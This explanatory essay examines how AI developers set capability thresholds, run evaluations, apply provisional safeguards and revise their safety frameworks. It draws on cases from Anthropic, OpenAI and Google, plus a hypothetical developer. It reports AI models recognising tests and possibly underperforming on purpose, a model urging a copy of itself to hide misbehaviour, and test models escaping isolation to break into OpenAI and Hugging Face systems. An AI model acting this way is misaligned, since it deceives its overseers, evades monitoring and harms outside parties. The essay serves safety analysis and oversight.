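Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. It still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but called such assessments "difficult and subjective".

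METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finished in April, found serious weaknesses in the survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1 percent.

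Five of the 16 employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but warned that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold.

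METR also objected more broadly that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger the threshold is meant to address, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. It could easily have improved the survey, and METR suggested more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 percent.

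Anthropic had also made the answer matter less by promising, after the previous model, that every more capable frontier model would get a sabotage report that met the standard for models over the threshold. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that the company's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model probably couldn't have hidden them. It adds that monitoring and the model's limited ability to carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult. It puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

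This is a sensible response to an unclear result, since misjudging the model's ability matters less if the developer meets the stricter standard anyway. But the new argument relies heavily on how the model behaves in tests. It also draws on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of reasoning won't cover all future models.

### Models that recognise tests

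IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have all shown that frontier models can already tell tests from ordinary use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that some models can change their behaviour depending on whether they detect a test.

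When a model recognises a capability test, its score is too low only if it then does worse on purpose. Recognition is more likely to distort the results of behavioural tests, such as those for monitoring.

Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the patterns of internal activity associated with that recognition. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The effect on other evaluations, including a test of biology knowledge, was limited, which is mildly reassuring about deliberate underperformance. However, the method mainly reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test, and reduced its unspoken awareness much less. Anthropic also suggests that suspicion of a staged scenario may be part of how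 the model recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would protect real users as well. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to check.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found such open misbehaviour reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

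Larkfield can look for deliberate underperformance with matched questions. Suppose virologists write 100 pairs of questions that they consider equally difficult, one about a harmless cell culture and one about a pathogen. If a version of L5 that doesn't refuse gets 80 percent of the harmless questions right but only 45 percent of the pathogen questions, lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap. Larkfield could then train the model briefly on a few correct pathogen answers. If its score on the remaining pathogen questions jumps to nearly 80 percent, it probably already had the ability. Larkfield could also put some test questions into records of ordinary laboratory work, where the model is less likely to recognise them as a test. A standard multiple-choice format is probably the easiest to recognise, so the quick test needs these checks at least as much as the detailed evaluation does.

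### A routine for checking the trigger

The first step is to compare past scores with determinations. Suppose Larkfield has screened 12 models over two years:

| | Models | Over the threshold | Not ruled out | Below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger fired | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Trigger didn't fire | 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Between one and four of the seven alarms were justified, depending on how many of the three unclear models actually reached the threshold. Larkfield should count those three separately. If it counted them as below the threshold, it would seem to have had six false alarms out of seven.

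Larkfield should also check whether models with higher quick scores do better in the detailed evaluation. If volunteers got more help from a model that scored 62 than from one that scored 79, the 300 questions may be measuring something other than useful advice. This comparison should leave out any determination that relied on the quick test or similar benchmarks, as METR's determination for GPT-5.6 Sol partly did. Writing down the expected result before each evaluation makes it harder to explain away a surprise.

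To find missed detections, Larkfield should re-test some of the five models that didn't fire the trigger, including the one that came closest to it and at least one chosen at random. Expert testing of the main bottlenecks would usually show whether a model needed a closer look, so Larkfield doesn't need to repeat the full five weeks for each. The evaluators should use current tools and prompts, since an attacker can apply those to an old model too.

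If a re-tested model is over the threshold, or the evaluators can't rule it out, Larkfield should lower the trigger below that model's score and evaluate every other model that the new setting would have flagged. A clean result is weaker evidence, because it would not be very surprising for all five models to be below the threshold even if 45 percent of similar models were over it. Snapshots from training runs would provide more cases, but a weakness in the test could affect every snapshot of one model in the same way.

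The third step is to check the matched questions and the written reasoning for signs that the model recognised the test or held back. An unexpectedly low score deserves as much attention as a high one. The Forum says it may indicate a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance, so Larkfield should investigate any new model that scores below its predecessor without an obvious reason.

Finally, Larkfield should retire a trigger that no longer separates models, either because the benchmark is saturated or because its scores no longer correlate with the detailed results. Anthropic's benchmarks for AI research had reached this point with Opus 4.6, which they could no longer clear even though the company believed it was below the threshold. Before switching, Larkfield should run the old and new tests on the same models, including some with clear determinations, and use the results to set the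 new trigger.

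## Acting between the trigger and the determination

Even after a trigger that passes these checks, a developer has to wait for the determination. L5 has scored 66, and Larkfield's committee won't decide for another five weeks. In the meantime, employees want to use the model, customers are waiting for it, and researchers want its help building the next one. Larkfield has to decide how much of this to allow before it knows whether the alarm was justified.

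### The options and their costs

Larkfield can carry on as planned, add provisional safeguards, limit the model to a small group of users, or stop releasing or training it. Any restriction is unnecessary if L5 is harmless and the trigger was a false alarm. But if L5 is dangerous, then until the committee decides, doing too little has the same effect as a missed detection.

| Option | Cost if L5 is harmless | Cost if L5 is dangerous |
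| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Nothing beyond the evaluation | Attackers have five weeks of full use, and they keep whatever they learn or steal |
| Add provisional safeguards | Filters block some legitimate work, and monitoring uses computing power | Persistent attackers get past some of the filters |
| Restrict access | Most customers wait | A vetted user may misuse the model or lose control of an account |
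| Hold the release | Lost sales, while competitors carry on | Employees still use the model, and thieves can still take the weights |
| Stop training | Idle machines and later successors | Thieves can still take the weights that exist |

OpenAI and Anthropic have indicated the size of some of these costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. According to Business Today, Brockman said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's estimate that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

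Some invented numbers show when each option is worthwhile. Suppose five weeks of unprotected use of a dangerous L5 would cause an average loss of $400 million. Filters and tighter security cost $3 million and prevent 80 percent of the loss. Restricting access costs $15 million and prevents 95 percent. Holding the release costs $70 million and prevents all of it. The best choice then depends on the probability that L5 is dangerous:

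| Cheapest option | If the average loss is $400 million | If it is $4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Below 0.9% | Below 0.09% |
| Provisional safeguards | 0.9% to 20% | 0.09% to 2% |
| Restricted access | Above 20% | 2% to 27.5% |
| Hold the release | Never | Above 27.5% |

Provisional safeguards are worth adding even on quite weak evidence, because they have few downsides. Holding the release is justified only if the possible loss is very large and the evidence is fairly strong.

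The result also depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that in tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried 20 different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. This is why OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring. If Larkfield had only refusals, it should restrict access at a much lower probability of danger.

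### Precautions in four earlier cases

Google took the mildest course with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), says the model reached the alert threshold for a critical level in cybersecurity, at which a model would give significant help with high-impact attacks. Google judged the model to be below the critical level. It kept the model available, planned more frequent testing and sped up work on the safeguards it would need at the critical level. This gave Google time to prepare without disrupting users. But if the evaluation had understated the model's ability, customers would have been using a dangerous model without the extra protection.

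When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter protections needed for a model over its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had not determined that the model was over the threshold. It had ruled out that possibility for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. The protections included classifiers for a narrow range of weapons questions and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights.

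*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the activation precautionary and provisional, and says Anthropic might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Customers got the model without waiting for a final determination, and most never asked the kind of question that the classifiers block.

OpenAI has twice applied the High label as a precaution, each time in its first use of the label in that field. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had described its preparations for that level the month before, so the safeguards didn't have to delay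 the launch.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) again says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. The company redirected requests that looked risky to an older model and let security professionals apply for fuller access. A programmer whose request was wrongly flagged got a somewhat worse answer.

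Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google was willing to say that its model was below the critical level, so it could leave its customers' access unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI's precautionary approach is safer when evaluators can't determine before release whether a model has reached that level, which is common in biology. But it also makes it easy to leave the question open. Three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary label in biology. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included GPT-5, didn't settle the question.

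### Astra, from 7 August to 1 September 2026

OpenAI did reach a determination on Astra, 25 days after its first public warning. Axios covered the precautions independently in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, drawing partly on a company briefing.

| Date | OpenAI's assessment | What happened to the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI pauses internal activities with Astra that don't meet its new security requirements |
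| 18 August | Astra may be at the Critical level | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run is still on hold, as are many jobs involving Astra |
| 28 August | No determination yet | OpenAI restarts the large run under the new requirements |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | OpenAI prepares a release with limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

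The Astra finding was only one reason for these pauses. OpenAI was already tightening its controls because of the Hugging Face break-in in July, and it attributes the two-week pause to that incident. The effects of the 7 August finding were narrower and easier to identify. Before then, OpenAI required monitoring only when it trained or evaluated its strongest models with tools. Afterwards, it monitored every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model.

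OpenAI also restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it declared Astra Critical, so it resumed work on a stronger successor while the current model's status was still undecided. This is defensible because OpenAI had made the restart depend on a safer training environment, not on a finding that Astra was harmless. A developer that already assumes the worst about a model can continue before the determination, as long as its safeguards are in fact good enough for the worst case.

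During the 25 days, OpenAI moved from preliminary results to direct demonstrations. By September, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of its material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

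The most important evidence came from expert-led tests on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. These results are much closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical than any benchmark score. But the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described results on only a few, so the company still had to judge whether those few were representative.

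Evaluators could settle the question quickly by running an attack and seeing whether it worked. Laboratory trials are slow, so a developer that applies provisional safeguards after a biological alarm should expect to keep them for months.

### Containing the evaluation

A detailed evaluation can itself cause harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, several of the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

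Thorough elicitation makes such an accident more likely, because the model has tools, very hard tasks and plenty of time, and it doesn't refuse. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than there are in the versions its customers use. In a later experiment, the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

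Evaluators can't leave all of those safeguards on without understating the model's ability, so they have to rely on protections that don't weaken the model, such as isolating the test computers and monitoring everything the model does. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but the models found unknown flaws in it. OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

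An OpenAI team had also noticed warning signs in late May, when it saw unauthorised communication and internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed once the immediate fault was fixed. Before Larkfield prepares a version of L5 that doesn't refuse requests, it should therefore decide who will watch the model, which signs will stop the test, and who can approve a restart. These rules must also cover models that Larkfield never intends to sell, because a safety process that only a planned release could start would miss a model like the one at OpenAI.

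Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents and briefly paused its own tests. The company also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

Pausing an evaluation is sometimes necessary, but it delays the evidence that a developer needs for its determination, so the provisional safeguards have to last longer. When OpenAI moved its paused work into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work. Larkfield could prepare a secure test environment in advance, so that evaluators can start as soon as there is an alarm.

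### Reviews at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before employees use a model and another before its release. These reviews let the company keep a model at an earlier stage while an evaluation is pending, a form of restricted access that a developer can plan in advance.

The danger changes as a model moves from research to employee use to public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. Public release adds many more users, some of whom will try to misuse the model.

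Stage reviews can miss a danger that appears mid-stage. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a fault in the network settings. According to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI in response halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

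Ordering a shutdown can take much longer than the shutdown itself, which takes about half a minute. Under rules it described in August, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so the decision could take up to an hour. An automatic stop avoids this wait but would interrupt harmless work more often, so it suits signals that are rarely wrong.

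The 30-minute rule is two-stage testing on a much shorter timescale. Monitors raise an alarm, people examine it, and the activity stops if they can't clear it in time. Larkfield could adopt the same default for its five-week evaluation by treating L5 as over the threshold if the committee hasn't ruled that out by the deadline.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Some provisional measures can start without a trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

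The rule addresses a danger that a release review would miss, because a model can speed up AI research without leaving the company. It also starts from the end of training, a date that is easy to establish internally. But Anthropic still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and whether a project improves capability or safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may do both.

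Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and perhaps a short round of expert testing, but not for Larkfield's five-week evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be long enough for that evaluation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the shorter wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He considers a future in which AI needs six more generations of Claude to improve itself to a decisive level, so the six waits would add up to 84 days.

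Even that overstates the delay, because research continues with the older model during the wait. If a new model would let researchers work 1.3 times as fast, waiting 14 days for it sets them back by only about three days. If it would let them work three times as fast, they lose about nine. With a 90-day wait, the delays would be about 21 and 60 days. The delay grows as models become more useful for research, but a 14-day wait can never delay research by more than 14 days per generation.

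The 14-day rule is thus a weak way to slow development. It could be more useful as time reserved for evaluation if Anthropic also promised to extend it whenever the evaluators needed longer. Amodei has said only that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic made a larger schedule change when it postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says that no incident prompted the delay and that the extra time helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because only Anthropic knew the original date. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. Embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection if they recorded the planned start date and the conditions for starting the run.

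### Acting on weak evidence

The main argument for acting early is that a developer can loosen a safeguard later but can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack. If OpenAI had kept its old controls until it was sure about Astra, a model at its highest danger level would have operated under them for another 25 days. With Opus 4, early action also helped customers, who might otherwise have waited months for a determination.

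The main argument against acting before the determination is that precautions can reduce the pressure to finish the evaluation. Once a company treats a model as High, a formal finding that it is High changes little, and the evaluators have newer models to test. Anthropic's earlier promise to meet the stricter standard for Opus 4.6 likewise reduced the harm a poor survey could do to the company.

Until the evaluation is finished, users may keep running into filters they don't need, and Larkfield has no result to check its trigger against. It also doesn't know how far L5 is from the next level, where filters might not be enough.

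The cases suggest that developers reach a determination sooner when precautions are burdensome. OpenAI's precautions for Astra disrupted its research, and it reached a determination in less than a month. Its High label in biology was much less burdensome, and OpenAI applied it as a precaution to ChatGPT agent and then again to GPT-5. There are too few cases to be sure, and cyber evaluations are also easier to finish. But burdensome precautions also create a risk, because they give managers a strong reason to want the evaluators to clear the model.

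Larkfield can protect the evaluation from both problems by setting a deadline and giving the decision to people who aren't responsible for sales. The safeguards should stay in place if the deadline passes without a decision, because otherwise the company could remove them by stalling. To keep itself under some pressure to finish, Larkfield could also promise not to train a larger successor until the committee has recorded its finding.

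### When to lift the safeguards

A developer has good reason to lift a provisional safeguard if it finds that the model is less capable than it feared or puts a better protection in place. OpenAI's restart on 28 August was based on better protection. It had also examined its paused jobs one at a time, so that each could resume once its environment met the new requirements. Examining jobs individually lets safe work restart early and gives an auditor something specific to check.

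The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI can reopen an earlier safety assessment when it gets new data, which could lead to lighter or heavier safeguards. The company may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, though such a release doesn't make OpenAI's own model any safer. A developer that relaxes its rules for this reason should record that decision separately, so that nobody later mistakes it for evidence about the model.

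Developers can test whether new protections are ready by trying them on past failures. When OpenAI prepared to redeploy a model that worked on long tasks, it recreated internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor in place. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. A developer should run this test before every restart, but it covers only problems the developer already knows about. People who haven't seen the monitor should also try to get past it with new methods.

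Larkfield could write its conditions down on the day the trigger fires:

| Provisional safeguard | Condition for lifting it |
| --- | --- |
| Filters on biology questions | The committee rules out the threshold, using a version of L5 that doesn't refuse, and an outside reviewer agrees |
| Limits on employees' use | Monitors catch the known failures and most of a new set written by an independent team |
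| Pause in training | The new environment withstands a planned attack, and staff show that they can stop the run quickly |

After five weeks, the committee may still be unable to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, as happened with L5. The provisional safeguards then become the regular ones, and Larkfield should set a date to review the evidence again. If the committee does clear the model, Larkfield can keep the filters running for another month without blocking anything. It could then see from the records what users ask for once the restriction has gone, and could resume blocking within minutes if the committee had made a mistake.

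## Revising thresholds

Larkfield could also lift L5's provisional safeguards without learning anything new about L5, by raising its capability threshold until the model fell below it. Raising a threshold is sometimes right, because developers set their first thresholds with little evidence and probably got some of them wrong. But a company in a hurry to release a model might make the same change, so outsiders need some way to tell the two cases apart.

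### Reasons to revise

| Reason | Evidence that would support it | What the developer should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threat model was wrong | Trials, incidents or expert studies show that the ability is less dangerous than expected, or more | The capability threshold |
| The test can't measure the threshold | Repeated tests of one model disagree, or experts reach different findings from the same results | The test, or the wording that makes testing impossible |
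| Models have passed the threshold | Detailed evaluations find models over it | Nothing at that level: the developer applies the safeguards and defines the next level |
| Competitors have changed | Rivals offer equally capable models with weaker protections | The response |
| The response costs too much | Records show how much legitimate work it blocks, and a cheaper safeguard protects as well | The response |

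Only the first reason concerns whether the ability is dangerous. If a trial showed that novices fail at cell culture even with perfect advice, because they lack the manual skill, Larkfield would have good grounds to raise its biology threshold. The same evidence would apply to a rival's model or to one Larkfield trained two years ago.

If a competitor releases a model that attackers can use instead of L5, holding L5 back may prevent little harm, and Larkfield might then choose a lighter response. It should still record L5 as over the threshold, because the release provides no evidence about what L5 can do. The warning will then still be in place if the competitor later withdraws its model.

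Of the reasons to revise a threshold, developers can most easily misuse the fact that models have already passed it. A manager might point out that a model has been over the threshold for a year without a successful attack. If filters were running all year, that may only show that the filters work. Even without filters, a quiet year is weak evidence of low risk. With ten serious attempts a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the risk is ten times what Larkfield tolerates, yet 99 years in 100 would pass without a successful attack.

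### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has revised it four times since. It said it added the threshold because models that do AI research could bring advances faster than the company can evaluate them, and because they may be an early warning that AI can automate research in other fields.

| Version | Date | What counted as reaching the threshold |
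| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Automating the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds with their own safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams; in practice, fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
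| 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, but the doubling refers to overall AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress for reasons that probably relate to automation |

Anthropic used the idea of fitting two years of progress into one before version 3.0. The 2024 threshold was roughly thousandfold growth in a year because Anthropic had estimated normal growth at 35-fold a year, and 35 × 35 is 1,225. The current policy's example starts from ninefold growth a year (threefold each from compute and algorithms), so doubled progress means 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. The two figures start from different estimates of normal progress, so the fall from about 1,000 to 81 doesn't mean that Anthropic lowered the threshold.

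Anthropic made the April change after readers noticed that "doubling" could refer to either capabilities or researchers' productivity. The difference is large. Suppose algorithmic improvement and compute growth each normally triple effective compute every year, for ninefold growth in total. If AI tools double the pace of algorithmic improvement, algorithms improve ninefold and effective compute grows 27-fold, which is only 1.5 times the normal pace. Doubling the overall pace would mean 81-fold growth. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times as fast as usual.

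Under the current wording, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is to replace all of the research staff at no more than five times the cost. For example, if a researcher costs $500,000 a year, the model must do the same work for $2.5 million or less.

The second applies only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. The three-generation rule prevents one unusually good release from raising the baseline. But the more AI contributes to research, the harder it becomes to estimate how fast people would have progressed alone.

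In July, Anthropic also decided that AI doubling the pace of progress would not cross the threshold if the overall rate stayed constant. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold growth a year without AI, perhaps because new ideas had become harder to find, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth in one (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep holding progress back, the trend may continue instead of accelerating.

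That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it leaves Anthropic at risk if the slowdown ends. If growth without AI returned to ninefold and AI tools still doubled the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold, even if the models had gained no new abilities. Anthropic can act on expected as well as observed progress, but only if it tracks AI's contribution separately from the total. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

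In November 2026, Anthropic decided on the basis of expected progress that it had met the threshold. METR's central estimate of the acceleration at the time was 1.9-fold, just under a doubling. The decision has less effect than it would have had under the earlier policies. It requires outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on such models, and it activates some promises that depend on what competitors do.

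Versions 3.0 and 3.4 say it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. Until February 2026, the policy had an earlier threshold, for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Version 3.0, which took effect two weeks later, has no threshold at that level.

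The entry-level threshold came earlier, but Anthropic's survey of its staff had shown that it was hard to measure. A company that wanted a threshold that was both early and easy to measure could test models on work its employees had already finished. Larkfield, for example, might collect 40 research projects that each took an employee a week, keep them out of the training data, and start the lighter safeguards when a model completes half of them without help.

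### The replication checkpoint and the argued case

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly meant that it could copy itself to new computers, pay for them and get around obstacles without human help. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would evaluate the model further and prepare the safeguards faster, but would not have to apply them yet.

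Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication ability at the levels it had first considered didn't call for the stricter protections. In effect, it claimed that its threat model had been wrong, which is the right kind of reason for moving a threshold. But the changelog doesn't give the evidence for this claim, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic learned something about replication or only became less worried.

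The same update changed how Anthropic decides whether a model is near any threshold. The 2023 policy specified tests in advance, and a model that passed them counted as over the warning level. Since 2024, evaluators have had to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that preset tests can miss new risks, that they can be stricter than the danger warrants, and that the best tests change too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand.

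The company had already run into the third problem. In 2024 it replaced its placeholder autonomy tasks with what it considered better ones, then found that its policy was ambiguous and might have required a formal policy change first. Such a requirement would be a bad rule because it would discourage evaluators from improving their tests.

An argued case has a different weakness because evaluators can nearly always find an argument, especially a few days before a release. With a preset test, everyone can see whether the model passed. Larkfield could keep some of the benefit of both by letting evaluators use any evidence they like, while setting in advance one test result that no argument can override.

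In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. It explained that thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. An advantage of the old promise was that a test would exist before anyone needed it, whereas the new review comes when the company is already busy with an upgrade.

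### OpenAI's changes and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI called its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, a "living document". The April 2025 version differs from it in several ways:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High and Critical | High and Critical |
| Persuasion | A category with its own thresholds | Removed |
| "Unknown unknowns" | A category | Removed |
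| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In one category with biological and chemical weapons | A research category, outside the main thresholds |
| Outside audits | Independent experts audit the test results | Outside review if OpenAI decides a release warrants it |
| Forecasts | OpenAI suggests it will forecast abilities and prepare early | Barely mentioned |
| Competitors' models | No separate section | OpenAI may relax its requirements if rivals release dangerous models without comparable protections |

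OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update's purpose as a sharper focus on specific risks, stronger requirements for reducing those risks, and clearer guidance on evaluation. Persuasion is the clearest test of this explanation. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said this was because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

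Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects that reason. He points out that the old Critical level described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests, and a model that could produce such content could plausibly cause severe harm. He accepts that society must also respond to AI persuasion, but doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* generally criticizes the company but approves of removing the category, because it focused on changing people's views rather than on the more worrying ability to deceive and manipulate.

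Google DeepMind added a threshold for persuasion five months after OpenAI deleted its persuasion category. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. This definition ties persuasion to severe harm, as OpenAI's criteria require, so OpenAI could have narrowed its category instead of deleting it.

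The change to audits has a simpler explanation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI had ignored its promise of independent audits, and calls the new wording weaker but more honest. Readers are better off knowing that no audit is coming than relying on one that never happens. But the original promise protected nobody if the company could break it and then delete it for the sake of accuracy.

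OpenAI announced a further rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, 11 days after it said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework and covers training as well as release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, which is consistent with that need. Constantin adds that most of the framework dates from 2023, and that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team behind it in July, a move the company described as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

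OpenAI appears not to have published the new version by early December 2026. Its September announcement about Astra still applied the 2025 thresholds. Later that month it was still working on a framework for its new training rules, and its November description of safety reviews describes current practice. OpenAI has thus tightened much of what it does without changing the text that outsiders can hold it to. It could drop the new practices quietly, like any other internal procedure, unless a law or another published commitment required them.

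Applying the old thresholds to Astra was the right choice. If OpenAI had announced a new definition of Critical in August and then found Astra below it, nobody could have told whether the result was due to the model's capabilities or the new definition.

### Google DeepMind's 2026 changes

Google DeepMind's framework has had four versions: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. Flynn and colleagues say the company added tracked levels in version 3.1 to help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. They also say the update gives more detail on how the company manages risk from start to finish.

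*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, identifies a second important change that this short explanation leaves out. Google raised its recommended security for models that people could misuse. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, with a 24-hour response team and background checks for staff who have sensitive access.

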